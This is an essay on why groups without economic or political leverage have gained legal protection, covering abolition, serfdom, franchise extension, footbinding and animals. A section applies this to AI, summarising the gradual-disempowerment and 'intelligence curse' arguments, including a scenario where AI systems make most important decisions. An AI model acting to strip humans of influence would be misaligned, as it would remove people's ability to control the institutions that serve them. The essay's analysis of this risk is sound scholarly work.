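# Moral progress for groups without economic or political leverage

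## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Over the past 250 years, many governments have passed laws protecting groups that had little power to force them to. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 voted to free the enslaved people in its colonies. Legislatures have limited what parents and employers may do to children and what owners may do to animals. Disabled people have gained civil rights in countries whose governments once sterilised them. Some of these groups could do a little for themselves, as enslaved people could by revolting, at terrible risk. Infants and pigs cannot strike, vote or fight, yet the law in many countries gives both some protection.

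There are three rival explanations. The group may have put on more pressure than is obvious, someone else may have stood to gain, or people with power may have accepted a loss because they thought they owed it to the group. Most cases mix these, so the dispute is largely about how much each contributed and whether moral concern has ever been enough on its own.

AI may leave nearly everyone without economic or political leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and states have served people's interests in large part because they needed people's labour and participation, and that AI could end that dependence. People would then have to rely on whatever else has protected the powerless in the past.

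"Moral progress" has a broad and a narrow sense. Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021), in *Moral progress*, describe a broad sense in which any morally desirable change counts. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell prefer a narrow sense in which a change counts only if people brought it about by exercising or improving their moral powers, so a tyrant's death from cancer would not qualify. The narrow sense would partly settle the question by definition, because it would exclude a law that passed only because it suited employers, and moral motives would then seem to lie behind whatever progress remained. This report therefore uses the broad sense and says that a group makes progress when it gains *protection*, meaning an enforced rule or institution that limits what others may do to the group or guarantees it something.

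None of this requires a theory of what makes one state of affairs morally better than another. Realists see moral progress as discovering truths that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, while pragmatists see it as getting better at solving the problems of living together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Progress*, the philosopher Dale Jamieson avoids this dispute by starting from paradigm cases that a wide range of ethical theories can accept, including the abolition of slavery and respect for animals. Jamieson concedes that his list may reflect the liberal culture of his time. Someone who doubts an item on it can still ask what caused the change.

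### Value is not leverage

*Leverage* means what a group can withhold from others or inflict on them to win better treatment, such as labour, votes, taxes or revolt. *Economic value* means what a group's work, bodies or land are worth to others. Economic value gives a group leverage only if the group can withhold what others value. The two are easy to confuse because a free wage-earner usually has both, since an employer who would miss her has a reason to pay her more. If she could not leave, her work could still be valuable without giving her leverage. Planters bought and held people because their labour was worth a great deal, and farmers confine animals for the same reason.

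Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how being more valuable to an employer can leave workers worse off. In their model, an employer chooses an amount of force, g, and pays for it. A worker who refuses the employer's terms suffers that force and then escapes to whatever life is available elsewhere, worth ū, so refusing is worth ū − g. More force therefore lets the employer offer worse terms. To get effort, the employer pays a wage when the work succeeds. The harder the worker works, the more often the employer owes that wage, and the more the employer saves by using force to avoid paying it. Effort and force therefore rise together. Coercion increases when what the worker produces sells for a higher price, and a coerced worker is worse off under a more productive employer. Better prospects elsewhere reduce coercion.

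In this model, labour scarcity can increase or decrease coercion. With fewer workers, output falls and its price rises, which makes forced effort worth more. But scarcity also raises what workers could earn in other sectors, which makes them harder to hold. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion increases if the first effect is larger and decreases if the second is. This would explain why serfdom declined in western Europe after the Black Death but intensified in the east, where towns were fewer and smaller.

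In *Contagious coercion*, Raster (2023) collected thousands of documents recording the labour that Estonian manors demanded of their serfs, and compared places that three plagues had hit to very different degrees. The last plague, of 1710–12, cut the population by an estimated 57%, from 400,000 to 170,000. Local death rates were unrelated to various earlier local conditions, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. Where the plagues had made labour scarcer, the burden on the surviving serfs rose substantially, and it rose more where they lacked outside options. The serfs' labour had become more valuable, but they had nowhere else to take it, because the Baltic German landlords controlled access to the towns and helped one another recover runaways. The evidence covers only one region and one kind of coercion, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that being needed is enough to protect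 a group.

Farm animals are the extreme case of a group without leverage. A dairy cow is valuable to her owner, but she has no outside option.

### A simple inequality

Three more terms complete the set. *Moral commitment* is willingness to bear a cost for a group's sake without expecting a return from it. A *third-party interest* is a gain that protecting the group brings to someone outside it, as when adult workers no longer have to compete with children. The *cost of protection* is what people with power give up, in money, lives or advantage, when the group is protected. Protection is then likely when

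P + G + mB > C

where P is the pressure the group can exert, G the gain to third parties, B the benefit to the group and C the cost of protection. The remaining letter, m, is concern for the group, averaged over everyone in proportion to their power. A person with a concern of 0.5 would give up 50 pence to bring the group a benefit worth a pound. The inequality is an aid to exposition. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real case, and politics does not add things up so neatly.

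A group's economic value can count toward both C and P. What others earn from exploiting the group is part of C, because they lose it when the group is protected. That value adds to P only to the extent that the group can withhold it. Enslaved field hands produced a lot for their owners but could withhold little of it, so C was large and P was small.

It also shows how protection can arrive without anyone coming to care more about the group. Suppose a class of people with a concern of 0.5 holds 10% of the power, and everyone else has a concern of 0.1. Then m is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. If that class grows richer or gets the vote, and its share of power rises to 30%, m becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22. Suppose also that the group can exert no pressure, no third party gains, and a law would bring the group 100 at a cost of 18. The law fails before the shift, because 14 is less than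 18, and passes after it, because 22 is more.

Something like this happened in Britain. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) traces the core support for abolition to the Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The three largest denominations of Dissent made up about 6% of adults in the mid-1830s. Dissenters as a whole made up an estimated 21% of the electorate after the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to much of the urban middle class. The two figures do not cover quite the same people, but the gap is wide. Dissenters also often held the balance between the main parties, which gave them more influence than their share of the vote. A plain average does not capture that extra influence.

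The closest precedent for the inequality is a verbal model in *What Helped the Voiceless?* (2020) by Mauricio, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum. In the model, a group's capacity to resist, its usefulness as an ally, inclusive values and pressure from other societies favor inclusion, while the profits of exploitation, the costs of inclusion and exclusive values work against it. Usefulness as an ally belongs under P here because the group can withhold its help. France, the United States and Cuba, for example, freed enslaved people partly to win their military support. A third-party interest is different because someone can gain from protecting a group that has no influence. Only such an interest, or moral commitment, could help beings with no influence at all. Mauricio concludes that the influence of excluded groups drove inclusion to a large degree and that theories based on benevolence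 miss most of the motives. However, the same cases suggested the model, so its good fit with them is weak confirmation.

### Inferring motives from the record

The hardest term in the inequality to observe is m, because people act from several motives at once. British abolitionists pitied the enslaved, and many also believed that God would punish England for the slave trade. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen attributed the calamities of the war with France to divine anger over Africa and the West Indies. Someone who supports abolition to escape God's wrath expects a return, so this is not moral commitment in the strict sense. But the return does not come from anything the enslaved could do, and the belief led people to accept material losses on their behalf. It seems fairest to count this motive as moral commitment, though it lasts only as long as the belief does.

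People can also use moral language to hide self-interest. The landowners of the Baltic provinces abolished serfdom themselves in 1816–19, as Enlightenment ideas were spreading among them. Raster doubts that they acted from altruism. Serf revolts had come first, and people generally agreed that agriculture needed reform. Afterwards lords evicted many peasants and went on exacting labour dues, which remained legal until 1849 in Livonia and 1856 in Estonia, and the former serfs' living standards fell. Conversely, people with moral motives may appeal to self-interest. Kaufmann and Pape note that abolitionist leaders in Britain usually played down the cost of each new step, so an advocate's assurance that reform will be profitable is poor evidence that money was the motive.

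In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) examine the claim that moral reasoning directly causes moral progress. They argue that supporting it requires showing that the reasoning and the progress occur together, that the reasoning came first, and that no shared cause explains both. They find that advocates of the claim have shown none of this for the historical cases. Moral arguments may come from people joining a change already under way. Growing prosperity may be a shared cause, since it may make people more generous and also make protection easier to afford. Rehren and Blunden conclude that nobody yet knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

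Choosing only successes makes the problem worse. In *The Narrowing Circle*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that people who see history as a steady widening of the *moral circle*, the set of beings whose interests a society counts for their own sake, leave out the times it shrank. Gwern's examples include gods, the dead and prisoners. Gods are a weak example, because people who stop believing in a being have not become callous towards it. Gwern's remark about treason is more useful. The United States has executed nobody for treason in decades, and Gwern asks whether Americans have grown more moral or are merely less threatened. In the terms above, a rise in m or a fall in C would produce the same absence of executions.

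The studies of protection have a similar problem. Mauricio chose policy shifts that had greatly benefited excluded groups. Kaufmann and Pape chose Britain's campaign against the slave trade because it was the most expensive international moral effort in modern history, and they know of no other clear case of the kind. A study like theirs can establish that a state will sometimes make large sacrifices for outsiders, but estimating how often to expect this requires a sample that includes failures.

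The most useful evidence to help separate the explanations is costs that people knowingly bore. If a group has no leverage and no third party gains, a law that passes implies only that m is greater than C divided by B, which is a small number when the law costs little. A costly law is more informative, provided that its supporters knew the price and paid part of it. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade while saying that they expected to lose exports to Africa if it was abolished. Signing the petition itself cost them little. Parliament went further in 1833, when it voted £20 million to compensate slaveholders, which was projected to require a 4% rise in taxes for ten years.

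When people vote against their own interests, that is evidence of the same sort. Liverpool was the centre of the British slave trade, and in 1806 its voters replaced Banastre Tarleton, a well-known defender of the West India planters, with a candidate who favoured abolition. One election proves little, because many things affect how people vote, but a pattern of such votes would be harder to explain away.

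Timing can rule out an explanation if the supposed cause came too late, but it often fits two competing explanations. For example, emancipation in 1833 came a year or two after a major slave rebellion in Jamaica, which Mauricio takes as a sign that resistance worked, but it also came a year after the Reform Act, which Kaufmann and Pape emphasize.

The best remedy is to compare similar cases, where they exist. The Estonian manors had the same laws and the same ruling class, but differed in how many serfs had died. Laws protecting children allow a rougher comparison, because children had no more leverage against a violent parent than against a mill owner, but the costs of protecting them were very different. According to Mauricio, laws against cruelty to children, which threatened few profits, came very soon after organisations began to campaign for them. If laws on child labour took longer,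 the difference would point to C, because the children were equally powerless in both cases.

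## The view that protection follows leverage

Many philosophers and social scientists have held that people with power protect others mainly because they have to or because they benefit from it. If this view is right, a group without leverage can hope at best for kindness, and only while kindness requires little sacrifice from the powerful.

### Hume's powerless creatures

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave this view its classic statement in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume held that rules of justice, which for him chiefly meant rules about property and promises, exist only because they are useful. To show this, he imagined cases in which the rules would serve no purpose and asked whether anyone would keep them. In one, a species of rational creatures lives among people but is too weak in body and mind to ever make them feel the effects of its resentment.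 Hume thought "the laws of humanity" would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not limit what people did to them. The creatures could own nothing that people wanted to take, and they would have only people's compassion to protect them.

These creatures are weak rather than stupid. The philosopher Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that they can obey orders and resent their inferior position. But they cannot make anyone feel the effects of that resentment, so they have no part in the conventions that create rights.

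Hume thought that people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He wrote that Europeans had imagined they stood in it to the peoples they called Indians, and had thrown off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". So by his own account, people who seemed powerless did not get the gentle treatment he thought they deserved. He thought women fared better. Men in many countries had the combined strength to stop women from owning anything, but Hume believed that women's charm and skill commonly broke up the men's alliance and won women a share of society's rights. Whether or not the history is right, this is an early attempt to explain a weak group's gains by a form of leverage that is easy to overlook.

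Hume also gave an account of moral progress, in which justice begins within the family, extends to other families when they unite, and reaches foreign societies once dealing with them is to everyone's advantage. By the same reasoning, justice could stop covering a group if dealing with it were no longer useful.

David Gauthier worked out a modern version of this view in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). If everyone pursues their own interest, everyone can end up worse off than they need to be. Two farmers who raid each other's fields, for example, would both gain from a truce. Gauthier identifies morality with the constraints that self-interested people would rationally accept in such situations. But a farmer gains nothing from a truce with a neighbour who is too weak to raid him and has nothing to trade. Gauthier accepts that animals and people born with severe disabilities therefore fall outside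 a morality based on mutual advantage.

Gauthier leaves out groups without leverage because others would gain nothing by bargaining with them. Eggers explains in *Applied ethics* that their inability to sign a contract is not what excludes them, since the agreement is purely hypothetical and nobody has to consent to anything. Gauthier also limits how people may treat one another before they reach an agreement, but those limits cover only people with whom cooperation is worthwhile.

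Hume and Gauthier were writing about what people owe one another, and many philosophers reject their conclusions. But their reasoning also suggests how people will actually behave, which is a separate question. Rules that benefit everyone who keeps them can survive without much virtue, but rules that benefit only the weak depend on the sympathy of the strong, which may fade once keeping the rules requires significant sacrifice.

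### Votes as a concession

The extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe is a good test of this reasoning, because the rich gave poorer people the power to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that ruling elites extended the vote mainly to prevent revolution.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite facing revolt extends the vote because the poor cannot rely on a promise of money, which the elite has no reason to keep once the crisis passes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a poor family has 100 a year and that the highest feasible tax on the rich would add 20. A revolution would destroy some wealth but leave the family with 110 a year for good. The poor can revolt only in occasional crises. If a crisis comes one year in fifty, a promise of help during crises is worth 120 this year and barely more than 100 a year on average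 afterwards, so the family does better to revolt. If the poor have the vote, their majority would keep the tax in place and the family would receive 120 every year, which is better than revolting. The elite agrees because it would lose everything in a revolution and only the tax under democracy.

The model also implies, surprisingly, that the elite can keep the vote to itself when crises are frequent. If crises come four years in five, the promise of help during crises is worth about 116 a year, which is better than a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state without extending the franchise.

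British history offers good evidence for this view. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill in 1831, opposed universal suffrage and said that his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots had spread across the countryside the year before. In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but most of the House of Commons saw no need. An economic slump followed, and in 1866 there were riots in Hyde Park. The next year Parliament passed a second Reform Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. MPs had heard the case for reform for years, so it seems unlikely that argument alone moved them, although the parties were also competing for new supporters.

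In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen looked for the same pattern across Europe between 1820 and 1938. Because a government's own policies affect unrest at home, they measured the threat of revolution by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries. They found strong support for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, and some evidence that wars also led to extensions of the vote. But revolutions abroad can spread ideas as well as fear, and the test does not fully separate the two.

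Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and middle-class pressure probably contributed too, especially to votes for women. One group's leverage can also end up helping another. The Reform Act of 1832, which Grey presented as a way to avoid revolution, gave more power to the Dissenters who wanted to abolish slavery.

The model assumes that the elite can never take the vote back, which matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to turn temporary leverage into lasting protection. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that people are hard to exclude once they can vote and have formed parties. Yet by their own account, France adopted universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote away from 2.8 million men with new restrictions in 1850.

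### Why being needed is not enough

Rioters have obvious leverage, but it is less clear that people are safe merely because others need their work. Domar (1969) came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Causes of Slavery*, arguing that landowners turn to serfdom and slavery where land is plentiful and labour is scarce.

Suppose a family can farm free land and produce 100 bushels a year. No landowner can hire the family for less than 100, so he earns nothing if it would produce only 100 on his estate. If he can tie the family to the estate and leave it 40 bushels, he earns 60, minus the cost of guards. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all coexist. On this account, people become free as population growth uses up the free land and makes their labour cheap, because landowners then gain less from force. A family with nowhere to farm may work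 for 45 bushels, so holding it in bondage would save the landowner only 5.

Scarce labour gives landowners a motive for bondage, but they also need a government willing to enforce it. Domar took his main example from the Russian historian Vasily Klyuchevsky. From the late fifteenth century Russia fought long wars that its taxes could not pay for, so the government gave its servicemen land, which was of little use without peasants to work it. According to Domar's 1970 article, many peasants were already hopelessly in debt to their landlords. The government gradually restricted peasants' freedom to move, and by the mid-seventeenth century they were serfs.

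Domar's hypothesis seems to conflict with what happened in western Europe after the Black Death. As VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* explains, several economic historians argued that labour scarcity there weakened serfdom, because peasants could leave for vacant holdings.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, labour scarcity can either increase or reduce coercion, because it raises both the value of forced labour and what workers can get by leaving. Coercion by some employers can also make it easier for others to hold on to their workers, because a worker who escapes may end up with another coercive employer, which makes escape less worthwhile. Coerced workers also have a reason to learn skills they could use elsewhere rather than skills that would make them more valuable to their present employer, who would then coerce them more.

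Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, applied this framework to 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, lords used more coercion where labour was scarcer relative to land, although the effect weakened as scarcity increased. All the villages belonged to one serf society, which removes many political differences from the comparison. It also makes the study better evidence of how much lords coerced their serfs than of why some countries had serfdom and others did not.

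Raster's finding that Estonian lords demanded more from plague survivors also suggests that being useful can make people targets for coercion. People who hold the leverage view should therefore not rest it on usefulness alone. This also complicates the outlook for people whose work AI replaces, since nobody would gain much by forcing them to work, but they would have no work to withhold either.

### The argument applied to AI

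*Gradual disempowerment* is a scenario in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways people keep large institutions serving their interests. People exercise explicit control when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. Implicit alignment arises because institutions need people, and it works even if nobody intends it. For example, a company pays wages because it needs workers, and the workers spend those wages at other companies, which have to meet their wants. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this dependence because they have never seen a society without it.

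If AI does a job better and more cheaply, firms that insist on employing people lose business to competitors that don't, and states that rely on people fall behind their rivals. Wages then make up a shrinking share of the economy. As people have less to spend, companies have less reason to produce what people want.

Governments, too, would need people less. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It also needs soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it, and officials, who use their own judgment when they apply the law. If AI replaces all these workers, soldiers, police and officials, citizens' explicit control over the government weakens as well. Strikes no longer hurt anyone, and a government with advanced surveillance can stop protests before they start. Elections may continue, but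 Kulveit and colleagues expect governments would lose less by withdrawing civil liberties.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the proceeds would only move the problem, because people would then rely on the state for their income when it no longer needed them for revenue. Companies could also use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would make each loss of influence harder to reverse.

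*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. It argues that states and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten the position of those in power by voting or revolting. Oil weakens the financial reason. A state that lives mainly on oil revenue, an example of what economists call a rentier state, has less to gain from schools and roads, and Drago and Laine expect the same of a state that lives on AI. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. By their figures, oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They suggest that the curse will be taking hold when governments depend on AI companies for similar shares of their revenue.

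Rentier states differ in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman expanded its public services rapidly, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that credible threats of revolt push autocrats to build welfare states. This fits the leverage view well, although two countries can differ in many other ways.

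Drago and Laine do not expect threats of revolt to protect people from the effects of AI. A ruler who makes concessions under threat still has no financial reason to care about his people and can return to repression later. Better surveillance would also let governments find nearly all their opponents, and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless.

Norway is Drago and Laine's main exception. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people have among the highest living standards in the world. Drago and Laine credit good government, since Norway had been a stable democracy with a capable and largely honest civil service for decades before it found oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those with relatively high levels of democracy did not. Norway is still a weaker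 counterexample than it looks, because Norwegians could vote, which is a form of leverage, and because oil supplied only about 30% of revenue, so the state had to raise most of its money in other ways. Norway shows that political leverage can secure people a share of wealth that they did little to produce, but it cannot show whether they would keep that leverage if the state did not need them at all.

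Drago and Laine give three reasons why states have come to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral and political changes that followed the Enlightenment, growing wealth, and incentives. They expect AI to increase wealth, affect values in complicated ways, and remove the incentives. One chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* grants that cultures and institutions are slow to change, but argues that incentives shape societies in the long run. It adds that abundance might not help people without power, because greed and competition between states have no natural limit. It borrows an example from the political scientists MacInnes and colleagues about the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was common enough to equip large armies of foot soldiers, and as rulers came to need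 those soldiers, power spread and inequality fell.

Drago and Laine later restated their argument for a general audience in TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* (2025). They describe work as most people's main bargaining chip and present a government that stops caring about its people as the worst case. They are wary of relying on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, because people would have to hope for money "that might never come". They would rather spread ownership of AI widely. This fits the leverage view, since ownership would give people something new to bargain with instead of leaving them to ask the powerful to be generous.

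The two AI arguments differ over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine expect people to control the most powerful organisations at least for a while, and those people might still feel some concern for everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems make most of the important decisions, and human concern might then have little effect.

### What the view predicts

In the inequality from the previous section, P is zero for a group without leverage, so protection requires G + mB > C. In the strictest version of the view, people feel no concern for outsiders, so m is also zero and the group gains protection only if a third party gains more than the protection costs. Hume's version is milder because he thought that people feel some compassion for the weak. If m is 0.02 and a law would bring the group a benefit worth 100, people with power would accept a cost of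 up to 2 with no third-party gain.

The milder version is more believable but harder to test, because cheap reforms are consistent with it. Someone who holds it should expect help for powerless groups to come late, after exploiting them is no longer profitable or once someone else wants the change. They should also expect reform to stop where it becomes expensive, and governments to withdraw protection if its cost rises sharply. A society that knowingly bore a large cost for many years, for people who could neither reward nor threaten it, would be strong evidence against both versions.

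The obvious objection is that powerless groups have still gained a great deal. Defenders of the view usually reply either that the group had more leverage than it seemed, as Hume believed of women, or that protecting it served a third party's interest.

Both replies may be right in particular cases, but together they could account for almost any counterexample, because nearly every group can cause some trouble and nearly every reform benefits somebody. To count as evidence, each has to imply something that could turn out false. If hidden leverage won the protection, protection should have come sooner where the group could cause more trouble, and politicians should have mentioned the danger, publicly or privately, as Grey did. If a third party's interest was responsible, the people who stood to gain should have pushed for the law, and the law should reach no further than their interest. Adult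 workers who wanted less competition from children, for example, had a reason to get them out of factories but no reason to protect them from their parents. Hidden leverage is least plausible for animals, so a defender of the view has to explain their protection by how little it burdens people or by how it benefits them.

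## The view that moral commitment can protect the powerless

Hume and Gauthier excluded the weak from justice because nobody gains by making agreements with them. Many philosophers reply that what people owe one another does not depend on usefulness. Some also argue that people can come to care about groups that are of no use to them, and that this has changed laws.

### Justice that does not depend on usefulness

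In a 1990 article, *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice*, Allen Buchanan contrasted two views of whom people owe justice to. Under justice as reciprocity, they owe it only to those who can contribute to a shared scheme of cooperation. Subject-centred justice extends that duty to anyone with certain needs or capacities, whether or not that person can help or harm others.

Buchanan also objected that a person's ability to contribute depends partly on the kind of economy her society builds. Someone who cannot read may do her full share in a farming village but find no work in an office economy. Anyone who limits justice to contributors has no way to ask whether the choice of economy was fair to everyone else.

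*Butchering Benevolence* (Sauer, 2019) describes a practical difference between basing people's status on their usefulness and basing it on their being people. Those whose status rests on usefulness can easily lose it when the economy changes. If a society protected people simply because they are people, they would keep that protection even when nobody needed their work.

Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) applies a similar criticism to disability, nationality and species. Its main target is John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Rawls assumed that the people choosing would be rough equals who could all cooperate for mutual benefit, and he put off the question of severe disability. Nussbaum argues that such theories confuse the people who design the rules with the people the rules should serve. A constitution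 should serve a woman with a severe cognitive disability even if she cannot help design it.

Nussbaum would instead guarantee everyone a minimum level of certain capabilities, such as bodily health and the ability to form relationships, and would extend a version of this guarantee to animals. Some contract theorists think they can include disabled people without giving up the contract. *Justice through trust* (2005), for example, considers a contract that rests on trust rather than bargaining.

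These are arguments about what people ought to do, and they could be correct without changing anyone's behaviour. Nussbaum accepts that her theory demands much more benevolence than a bargain does, and hopes societies can cultivate it. Whether they can is an empirical question, and there are several theories of how they might do so.

### Reasoning that is hard to stop

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that once people begin to reason about ethics, they tend to care about more beings than they set out to. In *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), Albersmeier connects this tendency to Singer's view that moral justification has to be disinterested.

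Suppose a hunter wants a bigger share of the meat. If he says only that he wants it, the others have no reason to agree. So he says that whoever makes the kill should get more, and he then has to accept the same rule when somebody else does. Once people are used to treating their own interests as no more important than their neighbours', someone can ask why their neighbours matter more than the next tribe. It is hard to give an answer that the next tribe would also have reason to accept. Singer thought that this kind of questioning would eventually lead people to extend their concern to animals, because animals can suffer.

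This process doesn't depend on what outsiders can do for themselves, so it could help even a group with no leverage. But people have to dislike inconsistency enough to give something up. In the inequality, arguments have to raise m among the people who would make the sacrifice, but some old customs survived centuries of good arguments.

### When a practice becomes shameful

Kwame Anthony Appiah tries to explain this delay in *The Honor Code* (2010). According to the historian David Brion Davis in *The New York Review of Books*, Appiah claims that duelling, footbinding and British slavery ended when people came to see them as dishonourable, long after the moral case against them was familiar. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with an earl who had insulted him, although duelling was illegal and contrary to Christian teaching. Appiah argues that duelling died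 out because merchants and lawyers took it up, which made it seem vulgar, and because people began to laugh at it.

Upper-class families in China bound their daughters' feet for nearly a thousand years. Parents expected their sons to marry women with bound feet, so a family that gave up the custom alone would have spoiled its daughter's chances of marriage. In 1898 the reformer Kang Youwei told the emperor that nothing exposed China to more ridicule. Reformers founded societies against the practice, and families came to accept that they should leave their daughters' feet unbound and let their sons marry women with unbound feet. One study of a conservative rural area south of Beijing found that the proportion of women with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

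Footbinding declined remarkably fast, but this is weak evidence that shame can move people to protect others at a large sacrifice to themselves. Once enough families changed together, each gave up very little. Kang also argued that mothers with bound feet had weak children, which put China at a disadvantage against other nations, so he appealed to the national interest as well as to shame. Parents were also protecting their own daughters rather than strangers.

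Concern for one's reputation, like fear of God's anger, counts here as moral commitment because the reward does not come from the powerless group. That concern lasts only as long as the people whose opinion matters disapprove of the practice that harms the group.

Davis thinks Appiah gives honour too much credit. For millennia hardly anyone protested against slavery, and large numbers of Britons, French people and Americans first encountered arguments against it in the late eighteenth century. If so, moral argument was still fairly new to the public when the campaigns began, and it may have done more to end slavery than to end duelling.

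Tam's position in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* is closer to Appiah's. Tam argues that the British public already knew slavery was wrong but put up with the slave trade because of a social norm. People follow such norms because they feel they owe it to the rest of the group, even if they privately disagree. On this view, the campaigners' achievement was to change what Britons wanted their country to be proud of. Davis and Tam disagree about what ordinary people believed before the campaign. This is hard to find out because someone who silently disapproves behaves much like someone who has never thought about it.

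### Security and surplus

Buchanan and Powell's *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) uses human evolution to explain why concern for outsiders sometimes shrinks, which neither argument nor shame readily explains. Buchanan and Powell point out that people have come to recognise the moral status of animals and severely disabled people. They say this is not explained by some writers' view that natural selection equipped people to care about relatives and those who return favours, so any wider concern must be fragile. They think that hostility to outsiders is a trait that develops only in certain conditions, much as some water fleas grow a protective helmet only when they sense predators nearby. People become hostile when life is harsh, or when enough of them believe that it is. When they are safe and well off, they can care more widely.

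Buchanan and Powell also point out that abolitionists and campaigners for animals typically made moral appeals in the face of strong self-interested opposition, and infer that those appeals partly explain the campaigns' success. The inference is plausible, but unsuccessful campaigns make moral appeals too.

Sauer objects that if this theory is true, the pessimists are mostly right. If people extend their concern only when they are secure and prosperous, they won't do so in poor and violent places, where outsiders most need it. Sauer adds that merely believing in a threat seems to have the same effect. People in a rich country might therefore withdraw their concern because they wrongly thought they were in danger, and a politician who wanted that result could try to frighten them.

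### Institutions that outlast sympathy

Sauer's solution is to rely less on people's feelings and more on institutions. A well-designed institution can get people to cooperate even if they care little about one another. Sauer's *Moral Teleology* develops this into a theory of history in which social change tends towards moral improvement, though improvement isn't guaranteed and there are periods of decline.

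Each generation inherits norms and institutions from the last, and Sauer argues that the process of passing them on favours the better ones. Improvements then accumulate in institutions, so people do not have to rediscover them. These improvements come from sources such as new moral ideas, social movements, technology and the growth of societies. As a society grows, for example, it has to let more people share in the benefits of cooperation, and it does so on fairer terms.

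Much of this is less reassuring for groups without leverage. A growing society has a reason to include new people who can cooperate, but not those who cannot. Sauer takes the book's motto from Ralph Waldo Emerson, who wrote that things refuse to be mismanaged for long. Several of Emerson's examples depend on leverage. A cruel ruler risks his life, and a government that taxes too heavily gets no revenue, but infants and pigs cannot impose either penalty. Emerson also says that juries will refuse to convict if the criminal law is too harsh. This example suits powerless groups better, because the jurors use their power on behalf of a defendant who may have none.

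Sauer's point about storing improvements does apply to powerless groups. An inspectorate can go on enforcing a law after the public has lost interest in the people the law protects. But governments can take away institutions' budgets and legal powers, so institutions protect much better against indifference than against a government determined to remove them.

### What argument may need

There are also intermediate positions, which give moral argument a real part in change but hold that it rarely works without help.

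The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues, in a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery and in other work, that power distorts moral reasoning because people who can impose their wishes on others tend to confuse what they want with what is right. One of her examples, which Tam discusses, is the French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet, who believed in universal human rights and wanted slavery abolished. He nevertheless argued for gradual emancipation because he imagined that freed people would form mobs and take revenge, and that their masters, though cruel, could teach them to use freedom responsibly. This is a difficulty for Singer because Condorcet's principle already covered everyone. Condorcet was mistaken about the facts, and checking one's principles for consistency does not correct factual mistakes.

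Anderson's remedy is for the oppressed to challenge the beliefs of the powerful through actions as well as words. Protests and revolts force a response from the powerful, who in her view "won't really listen to reason" while they can still routinely get their way. Actions can also provide evidence against those beliefs, as when formerly enslaved men served in wars and undermined the claim that they were unfit for freedom. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) adds that people can discover better norms through "experiments in living", in which they try a new arrangement and see how it goes. She regards change that results from such learning as more likely to be progress.

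Infants and pigs cannot contest their treatment in this way. If the powerful could learn only from the protests of those they harm, they could never have learned to treat either group better. Advocates can partly make up for this by gathering evidence of suffering and making it hard to ignore. Tam argues that this is closer to what happened in Britain, where enslaved people in the colonies did not take part equally or directly in the abolition campaign. Black abolitionists such as Olaudah Equiano contributed, but they were a minority.

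However, advocates can misunderstand the group they speak for. According to Anderson, white abolitionists often thought that enslaved people needed sympathy and protection, while black abolitionists demanded full political and legal rights. Her account implies that groups that depend on others to speak for them tend to gain protection from cruelty before they gain control over their own lives.

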